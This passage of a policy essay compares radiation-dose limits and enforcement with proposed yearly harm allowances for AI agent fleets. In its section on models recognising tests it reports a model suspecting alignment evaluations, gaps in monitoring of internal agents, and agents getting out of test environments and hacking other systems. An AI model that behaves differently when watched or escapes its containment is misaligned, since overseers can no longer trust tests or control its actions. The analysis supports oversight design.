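British law requires more. Since Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a coal mine, employers have had to take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, sets no fixed ratio, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis mentions costs of up to about three times the benefit for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it mentions a factor of two where the risk is low and ten where it is high. With a factor of two, the payment operator would also have to pay for a person to approve changed accounts, which would cut expected losses to $75,000.

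The British test suits AI fleets better than an even balance of cost and benefit, because the people at risk are usually outsiders who gain nothing from the fleet. It also leaves a margin for error in the operator's estimates. An operator that wants to avoid a safeguard has a reason to overstate its cost and understate its benefit, but skewed estimates are less likely to justify skipping the safeguard if the cost must exceed the benefit by a factor of two or more.

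The operator would adopt the first two safeguards even without a rule if it had to compensate every supplier in full. A duty to reduce harm matters most when victims cannot claim compensation or when the harm has no market price. For leaked medical records, a regulator would have to choose a counterpart to the $5,200 before anyone could judge which privacy safeguards were reasonable.

What counts as reasonable also depends on fleet size, because an operator can write a software check once and apply it to every payment, whereas lead shielding protects only the people behind it. The account check in the example prevents an average of five cents of loss per payment, so if its cost is fixed at $20,000, it pays for itself above 400,000 payments a year. A large operator should therefore have to do more than a small one. The standard will also change faster than in a nuclear plant, because better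 models and cheaper checks appear every few months. The operator should therefore repeat the calculation with each major update.

Safeguards for AI can also do harm, like the respirator in Higley's example. The separate error budgets that Rahman and colleagues tested stopped every attack, but agents could complete far fewer tasks. The useful work a safeguard prevents has to count against it.

### "As far as possible" in the EU's AI Act

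The closest existing duty is in the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage risks throughout a system's life. Under the European Commission's 2021 draft, providers had to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Taken literally, that wording would require the last safeguard in the table, which costs $167 for each dollar of loss it prevents.

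Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino criticised this wording in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). They argued that a narrow reading would be unworkable because a provider can nearly always reduce a risk a little further. They also argued that it would produce neither proportionate regulation nor trustworthy systems. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which added reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits. Because deciding which risks are acceptable involves values as well as facts, they also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and affected people to have a say.

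The final Act, adopted in 2024, only partly addresses the criticism. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", which still does not mention cost. But another paragraph confines the duty to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". A provider can therefore argue that a $10 million safeguard against $60,000 of losses goes beyond what the Act requires.

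The Act gives no price or ratio to settle such an argument, so it has the same weakness that the NRC finds in ALARA. The Act also applies to each high-risk system rather than to a fleet's yearly total, and a fleet that only pays suppliers would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

### Set triggers or an open duty

Graded triggers would suit AI fleets better than an open duty to do what is reasonable. Over decades, radiation protection has developed a profession with shared habits and an official price for harm, yet its members still disagree about when to stop reducing exposure. AI operators have no such profession or official price. Under an open duty, each operator would decide for itself what was reasonable and would benefit from a lenient answer. With triggers, an inspector would only have to compare a fleet's exposure with the trigger level.

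A regulator could copy the structure of the NRC's thresholds, which for workers are 2%, 10% and 100% of the yearly limit. An operator that expects its fleet to use a tenth of its allowance might have to pay for an independent audit of its error rate. If it expects to use half, it might need a person to approve changed accounts, and it would need written permission to exceed the full allowance. The triggers should depend on the operator's forecast as well as on losses so far, just as the NRC's depend on expected doses. If they depended only on past losses, the safeguards would start after much of the harm had occurred.

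Forecasts will miss a sudden fault. An update that misdirects every payment would use up a tenth of the allowance in about five minutes, so triggers based on forecasts cannot replace a daily cap.

Under triggers alone, operators can also skip cheap improvements. Suppose a fleet is expected to cause $40,000 of losses, just below the first trigger, and a $1,000 fix would prevent half of them. No trigger requires the fix, but a cost test would, because the fix costs less than the $20,000 of losses it prevents. A regulator could therefore make a cost test compulsory, publish a price for each kind of harm, and count harm to outsiders at no less than twice that price. It could exempt fleets whose expected harm is very small, but the exemption should depend on the operator's total expected harm, however the operator divides the work.

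## Measuring and recording exposure

An employer needs a figure for the dose to apply a dose limit, a trigger or a cost test. In radiation protection, doses are measured for the workers most likely to receive a significant amount and calculated for almost everyone else.

### One worker's badge

*Surveys and Monitoring*, part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a nuclear plant to supply a dosimeter to any worker whose yearly dose from sources outside the body is likely to exceed 10% of the limit. For the whole body, that threshold is 500 millirem. It is 100 millirem a year for minors and 100 millirem over the whole pregnancy for workers who have declared one. Anyone who enters a high radiation area also needs a dosimeter, however short the visit.

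The usual dosimeter is a badge containing a material that stores some of the energy of the radiation passing through it. A laboratory later heats the material or shines light on it, which makes it glow in proportion to the dose. A control badge, stored away from the source, shows how much natural background to subtract. The result may take weeks, so plants also use electronic dosimeters that sound an alarm during the job.

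The laboratory needs accreditation from a programme run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American measurement agency. To get it, the laboratory has to read badges exposed to known doses. The accreditation must also match, as closely as possible, the type of radiation the worker is likely to encounter.

Every badge has a detection floor, typically between 1 and 10 millirem, below which the laboratory cannot distinguish a dose from background and reports zero. If the floor is 10 millirem and the pipefitter changes badges monthly, a steady 9 millirem a month goes into the file as zero, although it adds up to 108 millirem a year, only about 2% of the yearly limit. Wearing each badge for three months would solve this, because the badge would show 27 millirem, but the employer would then learn of any larger problem later.

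A badge on the chest cannot measure radioactive dust in the lungs. The plant must therefore monitor what an adult inhales or swallows if the intake is likely to exceed 10% of the amount that would alone use up a year's limit. The Department of Energy's rule for its own sites, which FindLaw reproduces, requires monitoring at a lower level, an expected 100 millirem a year from all intakes.

Workers give urine samples or sit in front of detectors that pick up gamma rays from inside the body, and an assessor then works backwards to the intake. Suppose that a day's urine contains 2 becquerels of a substance, meaning two radioactive decays a second, and that a standard model of the body predicts that 0.1% of the intake leaves in urine on that day. If each becquerel taken in delivers 0.0005 mSv:

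2 ÷ 0.001 = 2,000 becquerels

2,000 × 0.0005 = 1 mSv

If the pipefitter inhaled the dust earlier than the assessor assumed, and only 0.05% of it now leaves the body in a day, the true intake and dose are twice the assessor's estimates. The internal dose recorded in a worker's file therefore depends on a model as well as a measurement.

### The file and the registry

*Records of individual monitoring results*, another section of the federal code, requires the plant to update the pipefitter's record at least once a year. The record has separate entries for the whole body, the lens of the eye, the skin, the limbs and any intake. The plant must keep it until the NRC ends the plant's licence.

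When the pipefitter moves to another plant, that plant has to find out what dose the pipefitter has already received that year. *Determination of prior occupational dose* lets the plant accept a signed statement from the worker or the last employer, or get the figures by telephone or email. This is quick, but a worker who wants more shifts has a reason to understate the total.

If the records for a quarter are missing and the pipefitter may have received a dose in that time, the new employer must reduce the year's allowance by 1.25 rem, a quarter of the annual limit. During the NRC's 1991 revision of the rules, a commenter objected to recording "fictitious" doses in such cases. Under the present rule, the worker's history shows the quarter's records as missing, and the 1.25 rem reduces only the dose the worker may still receive that year.

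That deduction is cautious for most workers, whose real dose in a quarter is far smaller, but too lenient for someone who received 3 rem in the missing quarter. That worker could receive another 3.75 rem and finish the year at 6.75 rem, well over the limit, with no breach on record.

Some employers must also report each monitored worker's dose to a national registry by 30 April of the following year. *Reports of individual monitoring* lists these employers, which include nuclear plants, industrial radiographers and fuel processors. For 2024, 166 licensees reported on 133,240 monitored individuals, according to *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* (Brock, Hagemeyer and Holcomb, 2026). Many were the same people at different sites, and after adjusting for this, Brock and colleagues counted 90,579 people. About a quarter of them had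 worked for two or more licensees that year.

The adjustment raises the average measurable dose from 0.11 rem to 0.16 rem, about 3% of the limit, because it divides the same collective dose among 42,352 people instead of 59,338. The detection floor matters less, since the collective dose would be about 7% higher if each of the other 48,227 people had received 10 millirem.

The NRC (2023) uses these reports to judge licensees' protection programmes and to plan inspections. But it cannot use the registry to stop a worker from exceeding the limit, because the registry contains no doses for the current year. The NRC's *Disclaimer and Limitations of REIRS Database* also notes that the registry leaves out facilities the NRC does not regulate, and that its records from 1969 to 1994 may be incomplete because employers then had to report a worker's dose only when the worker left. If the registry and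 an employer's file disagree, the file takes precedence. The NRC's 2026 proposal would add a reporting threshold for monitoring results, so low doses might no longer reach the registry.

### Doses that nobody measures

NRC's *Radiation Exposure Information and Reporting System (REIRS) for Radiation Workers* explains that the registry covers only workers. Members of the public don't wear badges, so a licensee usually calculates their dose from an exposure scenario. For releases from a nuclear plant, the NRC describes a hypothetical "maximally exposed individual", whose diet, time spent nearby and other habits lead to the highest exposure possible in the plant's surroundings. If the dose calculated for this person is within the limit, the doses of people who live near the plant should be too.

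A hospital can use a wall monitor to estimate the dose to visitors in a waiting room next to a radiation source. If the monitor records 400 millirem in a year and the hospital assumes nobody spends more than 5% of the year in the room, the calculated dose is 20 millirem. A visitor who is there for 1% of the year receives 4 millirem, so the calculation overstates that visitor's dose by a factor of five. This method works well for checking compliance with a limit, but multiplying 20 millirem by the number of visitors would greatly exaggerate the collective dose.

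The method also assumes that the imagined person is exposed more than any real member of the public. If a receptionist who counts as a member of the public sits in the waiting room for 20% of the year, the true dose is 80 millirem, four times the calculated figure, and no badge reading would reveal the mistake.

### Lead over the dosimeters

On 1 December 2011, nine workers at Japan's wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant covered their dosimeters with small lead plates for three hours. A supervisor had suggested this to keep their recorded doses low so that they could go on working there, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nine Workers at Fukushima Plant Faked Dosimeter Readings* (2012). The company involved was Build-Up, a subcontractor of the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

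Some workers refused, and a senior official of the subcontractor warned them that they would lose their jobs and any chance of work at other nuclear plants, according to an Asahi Shimbun report that the campaign group Beyond Nuclear reposted as *tepco subcontractor used lead to fake dosimeter readings*.

The newspaper revealed the deception in July 2012, more than seven months later, and quoted from a recording of the supervisor's meeting with the workers. Nobody knows how common the practice was. Build-Up's president said the executive responsible had admitted to doing it once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan investigating if Fukushima workers hid radiation exposure* (2012). The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan investigates alleged cover-up at nuclear plant* reported that the case was believed to be part of a widespread practice. The workers had thrown the plates away in the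 grass by the time officials searched for them.

TEPCO and a group company later tested such covers and found that they cut readings by about 30% (The Asahi Shimbun, *Lead shields masked radiation readings up to 30%*). The hidden dose may have been small over three hours, but a worker who always used a cover could receive 71 mSv before the dosimeter showed 50 mSv, Japan's limit for a single year.

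Laboratory accreditation does not prevent this, because a laboratory can read a shielded badge perfectly and still report too low a dose. A second, independent measurement might prevent it. If a survey of the work area had found 2 mSv an hour, three hours there should have given each worker about 6 mSv, and nine badges that all showed about 4 mSv would have looked suspicious. Penalties for false records deter tampering only if someone is likely to discover it.

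The limit gave the workers and the subcontractor a motive to keep readings low, because with high readings the workers would have lost their jobs and the subcontractor its workforce. An AI operator whose fleet has to stop when its allowance runs out would have a similar motive, and it would usually own the instruments that take the readings.

### What could serve as an AI fleet's dosimeter

A radiation badge measures a worker's exposure, not whether the worker develops cancer. The equivalent for an AI fleet is a record of its actions, with an estimate of the expected harm from each. The harm itself may appear much later or never, so an operator needs several kinds of record.

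| Record | What it contains | When it is available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Every payment, message or file change | At once | Whether the action did harm |
| Automated monitor | Actions that look wrong | Within seconds or minutes | Errors that look normal |
| Settlement records | Refunds, reversals and unrecovered losses | Days to months later | Harm that involves no money |
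| Incident reports | Harm that someone noticed and reported | Weeks later or never | Harm that nobody connects to the fleet |

For the fleet that pays suppliers, the log gives the number of payments and the settlement records give the loss per payment. Both must cover the same period. If suppliers take 30 days to report a missing payment, a fleet that makes 5 million payments a year always has about 411,000 whose outcome is still unknown. At one error in 10,000, those payments contain about 41 errors and $41,000 of losses, or 8% of the fleet's $500,000 allowance. This is another reason to deduct the expected loss when each payment goes out and correct the estimate later.

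Automated monitors are faster, but a small change in a monitor's accuracy can look like a large change in the number of errors the fleet makes. Suppose this fleet makes 500 errors a year, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of correct payments. It produces 450 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones. If the false alarm rate then drifts to 0.11%, there are 500 more alarms, and an operator who still assumes the old rate would conclude that errors had more than doubled. Nuclear plants have to recalibrate their radiation instruments periodically for similar reasons. An AI operator could recalibrate a monitor by planting payments with known errors and counting how many it catches, and by having people check a sample of its alarms.

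Incident reports undercount harm, but an operator that has two separate ways of finding incidents can estimate how many both have missed. Say customers report 200 misdirected payments, an internal audit finds 100, and 40 appear on both lists. The customers have found 40% of the audit's cases. If they find the same share of all cases, the total is:

200 ÷ 0.40 = 500

The two lists together contain 260 cases, so about 240 were missed. The true number missed is probably higher, because obvious errors are more likely to appear on both lists and subtle ones on neither. The method does not work for harm that neither group can see, such as a leaked diagnosis that the patient never hears about.

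An operator could also calculate the expected loss for the most exposed outsider. A supplier that receives 20,000 payments a year from this fleet can expect to lose $2,000, but the fleet's total would not show how much of the loss falls on that one supplier.

Gaps in the logs need a rule like the one for missing dose records. When logs are missing, the regulator should deduct from the allowance the most the fleet could plausibly have lost in that period, for example the daily cap for each missing day. If it deducted only a week's share of the allowance, about $9,600, for each missing week, an operator could profit by deleting the logs of any week with larger losses.

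AI has no counterpart to the accredited dosimetry laboratory, and AI companies promise little independent checking. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, so there would often be no numerical limit to compare even an accurate measurement of harm against. These scores rate written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

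### Three million clean trials

A fleet that has not yet started work has no settlement records, so its operator has to estimate the failure rate from tests. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

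(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the operator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the upper limit is 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials if there are no failures, and about 4.7 million if there is one.

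A model has to be much better than the required standard to pass such a test reliably. An operator that needs to show an error rate below one in 10,000 must complete 30,000 trials without an error. A model with half that error rate would pass 22% of the time. A model would need an error rate of about one in 285,000 or lower to have a 90% chance of passing.

Someone also has to judge whether each trial was clean. Checking 3 million results at a minute each would take one person nearly 30 years of full-time work, so the operator would have to automate most of it and measure how many failures the automated checker misses.

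The trials must also be varied enough. An operator could reach 3 million trials by running 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios 3,000 times each, but if a fault appears in only one scenario in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 would include it. The old trials also become much weaker evidence after a major update to the model.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues reduces the testing needed. It relies on their finding that the highest probability of a harmful answer in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 100,000, and the riskiest of 10,000 once in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million queries would do so once in 100.

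The forecasts covered behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power. They extended to up to a thousand times the number of queries tested, so 3,000 test queries could support a forecast for 3 million. A forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the test queries match real ones.

To build and test a monitor, an operator needs to know what a model's failures will look like, which a forecast of how often they will occur does not show. *PosteriorBench* (2026) benchmarks methods for finding realistic examples of rare behaviour. Its basic method, rejection sampling, is to run the model repeatedly and keep only the transcripts that contain the behaviour. If the behaviour occurs once in a million runs, collecting 100 examples takes about 100 million runs.

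The benchmark therefore scores faster methods on how many runs they need to get started, how realistic and varied their examples are, how often they produce the behaviour, and how many resources each example takes. None of the earlier training methods tested beat a simple baseline, which collects real examples by rejection sampling and then trains the original model further on them. The baseline still relies on slow rejection sampling to find its first examples. The benchmark also defines some behaviours by text patterns, such as profanity or a sudden change of language. A program can recognise these instantly, but recognising harmful medical advice may take an expert.

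### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently when it suspects a test, whereas a radioactive source gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone nearby is wearing a badge. This is the most important difference between the two kinds of measurement. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

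A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the evidence from a clean test, though it does not prove that the model changes its behaviour. If a model suspected a test in 96% of 3 million clean trials, only 120,000 trials would show how it behaves without that suspicion. By the rule of three, those trials would support a failure rate below one in 40,000, rather than one in a million. Even this assumes that the model reveals every suspicion. More trials of the same kind would not help if the model recognised all of them as tests.

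An operator can measure exposure during real work by logging every action and afterwards choosing at random which ones to audit. The model then cannot tell which actions an auditor will examine. But the audit finds harm only after it has happened, and it works only if the logs are complete. The evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026).

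Records that someone else keeps are the best check on both the model and the operator. A bank's settlement records can show a missing payment even if the fleet's own log does not, just as a survey of the work area could have revealed the shielded badges at Fukushima. A regulator could require operators to reconcile their logs with the bank's records every month. There is usually no outside record of leaks or bad advice, so an allowance for those harms would depend much more on the operator's own logs.

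## Enforcing the limit

A dose record protects a worker only if someone must act when the total passes the limit. In radiation protection, the employer must act, because it legally needs the regulator's permission to operate.

### The licence behind the limit

With a few exemptions, nobody in the US may possess radioactive material without a licence from the NRC or from a state that regulates under an agreement with it. Storing the material counts as possession. In 1994 the NRC cited a firm for keeping three density gauges after it lost its licence. The firm replied that the gauges had sat unused in its office for more than two years.

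The licensee is responsible for the dose of everyone who works under its licence, including contractors. The NRC only has to show that the dose exceeded the limit. It does not have to prove that the dose made anyone ill, which would be nearly impossible for a single cancer.

### From the first call to the penalty

The deadlines after an overexposure depend on its size and on how suddenly it happened. eCFR's *Reports of theft or loss of licensed material* sets them out:

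| What happened | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|
| An event may have given someone 25 rem or more to the whole body, or threatens to | Notify the NRC immediately |
| A loss of control may have given someone more than 5 rem within 24 hours, or threatens to | Notify the NRC within 24 hours of discovery |
| Any dose passed a legal limit | Send a written report within 30 days |

The written report must estimate each person's dose, explain the cause and list the steps to prevent a repeat. The licensee must also send exposed people their own dose estimates, no later than it sends the report to the NRC.

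Inspectors may then visit, and the NRC assigns any violations a severity level from I, the most serious, to IV. Levels I to III count as "escalated", and each has a base penalty. The licensee may pay less, or nothing, if it found the problem itself and corrected it well. The NRC took 71 escalated actions in 2025, 46 of them against users of nuclear materials and 23 against operating reactors, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

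On 8 April 2025, two workers at Curium's plant in Noblesville, Indiana, took a container of radioactive waste out of its shielding. For 20 minutes nobody checked how far the radiation had risen. It had passed 1,000 roentgens an hour, but the workers' meter was reliable only up to 10. Curium had set their dosimeter alarms below the radiation level already present throughout the work area, so the alarms could not alert them to the new danger.

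The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2025) gives the two workers' doses since January as 13.8 and 9.9 rem, against a yearly limit of 5. One of them had also received 240 rem to the skin of the lower legs or feet, where the limit is 50. Inspectors arrived three days after the accident and returned twice. In December the NRC classified the violations together at Severity Level II and proposed the base penalty of $72,000. It gave Curium credit for correcting the problems but not for finding them, because the accident had revealed them.

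Curium kept both workers out of restricted areas for the rest of the year, which was nearly nine months. A worker who passed the limit in December would be kept out for only a few weeks before a new yearly allowance began. After that, the excess reduces only the worker's lifetime allowance for planned special exposures, which no licensee has ever used.

The penalty was low by the NRC's own measure of harm. The two doses add up to 23.7 person-rem, which comes to about $123,000 at $5,200 per person-rem. Curium also had to pay for an investigation, new procedures and new training, and those costs may have mattered more to it than the fine.

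### Repeated breaches and false records

Mallinckrodt, which made radioactive drugs near St. Louis, had many more overexposures. On 31 March 2000 a contract worker picked up a highly radioactive part by hand and received at least 510 rem to the thumb and forefinger. The company reported the incident on 13 April, according to NRC (2000). Later reviews found that other workers had been handling unshielded vials for years. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2000) lists 31 breaches of the 50-rem limit for hands, involving 15 people, between 1996 and 2000.

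The base penalty at Severity Level I was then $27,500. The NRC raised it to $125,000 because of the number and size of the doses, the years over which they occurred, the warning signs the company missed and its poor record. The NRC later reviewed another 82 overexposures. The fine works out at about $4,000 for each of the first 31 overexposures, or $1,100 for each of the total of 113.

Six months before the fine, the NRC issued Mallinckrodt a *Confirmatory Order Modifying License*. The order took effect at once and required the company to hire an independent organisation to assess its safety programme. This probably helped the workers more than the fine did, because the company had to examine how it handled radioactive material throughout the plant.

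Penalties for false records vary widely. In January 1999 the NRC proposed an $8,800 fine for Marshall Miller & Associates, a Virginia company whose employees had deliberately skipped radiation surveys and falsified survey and training records. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Materials Licensees* also describes a much harsher outcome for Mattingly Testing Services, a radiography company in Montana.

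In March 2009 Mattingly settled nine violations, five of them wilful according to NRC (2010). They included giving the NRC incomplete or inaccurate information and letting an assistant work without a dosimeter. The NRC agreed to take no further action on them because Mattingly promised improvements. Mattingly then failed to carry out several of the improvements, lost a radiography device in a public place and wilfully failed to report the loss at once. Its president also gave an investigator false information under oath. The NRC revoked Mattingly's licence in September 2010, and a settlement barred the president from licensed work until September 2017.

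Mallinckrodt kept its licence after 31 overexposures, while Mattingly lost its licence for deception and broken promises. It makes sense to treat deception more severely, because a regulator that relies on licensees' records cannot supervise a licensee that falsifies them. The NRC also acts against individuals. It cited a senior technician at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia who had copied old survey results instead of entering the areas to take new ones.

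An AI regulator could copy the discount for operators that find and correct their own problems. An operator sees most of its fleet's errors before anyone else does, and it will look harder for them if a prompt report lowers the penalty. Operators that delete or alter their logs should not get the discount.

### Fewer reports under the 2026 proposal

The NRC's 2026 proposal would no longer require some of these reports. A licensee would have to report an unplanned breach of the 5-rem limit only if the worker's five-year total passed 25 rem. For a member of the public, the five-year threshold would be 500 millirem.

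Sudden accidents would still be reported, because the draft keeps the 24-hour notification, and any event that requires one also requires a written report. Curium would also have had to report the skin dose, because the five-year test covers only the whole-body limit.

The reports most likely to disappear are those about workers with low earlier doses who gradually exceed the limit. The duty to send the worker a copy would also lapse, because it applies only when the NRC gets a report. The worker's long-term risk may still be within what the limits allow, but a five-year average can hide an employer's failure to keep track of a running total, which a breach report would reveal.

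The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects inspectors under the new rules to stop asking whether a plant's ALARA goals are strict enough and to concentrate on the limits. One of the six violations at Curium was a failure to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, so it would have no direct equivalent under those rules.

### Raising the limit in an emergency

Sometimes the work is too important to stop when a worker reaches the limit. On 14 March 2011, three days after a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Japan's government raised the limit for emergency workers there from 100 to 250 mSv. Under the linear model, the extra 150 mSv raises a worker's risk of fatal cancer by about 0.75 percentage points. The alternative was to withdraw experienced staff while the reactors were still out of control.

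Six workers exceeded even the higher limit. Two of them, both control-room operators, received more than 600 mSv each, mostly from inhaling radioactive iodine. None of the six developed acute radiation syndrome. TEPCO moved them to work without radiation exposure, and the health ministry set up long-term medical checks for emergency workers, with cancer screening for those above 100 mSv. The government restored the ordinary limits for nearly all workers in December 2011.

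An AI allowance would need a similar exception for emergencies, such as when a fleet directs ambulances during a flood. The government should decide when the exception applies, as Japan's did, because an operator could otherwise declare an emergency whenever its allowance ran low. The exception should also have a new ceiling and an end date, and the extra harm should stay on the operator's record.

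### What regulators can do to AI companies now

Neither the EU nor the US requires a company to have a licence to run a fleet of AI agents. For general-purpose models, the closest requirement is in the EU's AI Act. The provider of a model trained with more than a set amount of computation must notify the European Commission, but does not have to wait for approval.

The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, thousands of times the fine for Curium.

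The first test may come soon. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such testing outside the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, an allowance enforced under the Act would not cover harm that a fleet does before its model goes on sale.

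These powers would suit an allowance that a developer holds for faults in its model. They would suit a single deployer's allowance less well, because restricting a model affects every company that uses it. The Act also sets no limit on the harm a fleet may cause in a year, so the Commission has no total to enforce.

Reporting duties have a similar gap. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives them 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 after a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 after a death and 15 after other serious harm. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

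In each case, the duty to report depends on how bad a single incident is. A misdirected $5,000 payment would not qualify, even if it were the ten-thousandth. To enforce an allowance, a regulator would need a reporting duty like the 30-day one for radiation, which applies when a total passes its limit, however small the last addition was.

Stopping a fleet also requires a working way to halt it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system is one of several controls on OpenAI's own work with frontier models, but the same figure gives a rough idea of what a halt could achieve elsewhere. The fleet that makes 5 million payments a year would send about five more in that time. A fleet that takes a billion actions a day would take 405,000 more. If a fault made all of those actions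 fail, they would exceed the fleet's normal failures for a whole year at a failure rate of one in a million.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. An allowance could shorten the delay if software gave the order when the balance reached zero, or refused any action that would exceed the balance.

### How regulators stop a fleet of driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the closest thing to a regulated AI fleet. The cars in each fleet run much the same software, one company operates them, and a regulator can take them all off the road at once.

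In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy driverless cars. The DMV can suspend the permit if it finds that the cars are not safe for the public or that the company misrepresented their safety. The suspension takes effect immediately where public safety requires it.

The DMV used these powers against Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023, after several incidents, including a collision with a fire engine in San Francisco, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet there. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with no end date, saying the cars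 were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve cars before sale. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the owners and fix the defect free of charge. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall. For a driverless car, the remedy is often new software. In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a crash. In 2024, it also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for omitting from its crash reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

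Regulators can cap the size of a fleet, though they have seldom done so. California's statute on autonomous vehicles lists a cap on the total number deployed among the rules the DMV is to consider. Draft regulations that the DMV published in April 2025 would let it restrict a company's fleet size, routes or hours instead of suspending the whole permit. Federal law limits exemptions for cars that do not meet ordinary safety standards, such as those without a steering wheel, to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any twelve months. Congress has debated raising that number since 2017.

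Neither regulator keeps an account of the harm a fleet has done. The DMV acted on its judgement after particular crashes, so Cruise could not have known how many it could have before losing its permit. An allowance would make that point predictable. It would also be easier to defend in court, provided the regulator could justify the number.

A cap on vehicles works because each car can do only so much driving in a day. An AI operator could meet a cap on instances by giving each instance more work, so a regulator would have to cap the number of actions instead.

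### When the allowance runs out

Stopping a fleet that has used up its allowance can do more harm than letting it continue. Suppose the payment fleet makes slightly more errors than expected, 1.2 per 10,000 payments, and uses up its $500,000 allowance by the end of October. About 833,000 payments remain for the year. If the fleet stops, human clerks take over, and they misdirect 2 payments per 10,000.

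Suppose also that a tenth of the payments go to new or changed accounts and that these cause 80% of the fleet's losses. The operator has four options:

| Response | Payments the fleet still makes | Its expected losses | Clerks' expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 833,000 | $100,000 | – | $100,000 |
| Slow to half speed | 417,000 | $50,000 | $83,000 | $133,000 |
| Give clerks the new and changed accounts | 750,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 | $37,000 |
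| Stop | 0 | – | $167,000 | $167,000 |

Stopping the fleet brings its own losses to zero but produces the worst result for suppliers. The best option is to take away its riskiest work and leave the rest. That ranking depends on the accuracy of the clerks who take over the work. If they were more accurate than the fleet is even on its safest payments, a full stop would be best, leaving aside their wages.

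Stopping a fleet can cause other problems. A company that relies on one may no longer employ the clerks who used to pay its suppliers, so the suppliers would go unpaid. A sudden halt can also be dangerous. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian while it was trying to reach a safe place to stop. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stalled at junctions and blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one. An operator should therefore plan and rehearse a shutdown, and keep enough staff or a second system for work that cannot wait.

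Restriction is the right first step when losses are small and steady and can be compensated. A full and immediate stop is right when a sudden fault uses up the allowance, since nobody yet knows how large the loss will be. It is also right when the harm is severe and irreversible, unless stopping would endanger more people.

A fleet that keeps working under restrictions will still exceed its allowance, by $20,000 in the example. The regulator could deduct the excess from the next year's allowance, although the rules for radiation workers do not do this. Alternatively, the operator could apply in advance for a higher limit. The NRC proposes this procedure for public doses. A licensee would have to show why it needs the higher limit, for how long, and how it would control doses. The NRC expects to approve mainly requests that are temporary or affect few people. An AI regulator should be at least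 as strict, or operators would treat the first limit as negotiable.

The penalty for ignoring the limit also has to grow with the excess. If the operator earns $1 per payment, it gains $833,000 by carrying on until the end of the year, and a flat fine of $72,000 would take only a small part of that. A fine larger than the profit on the extra payments, on top of compensation for suppliers, would remove the incentive.

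### Open-weight models

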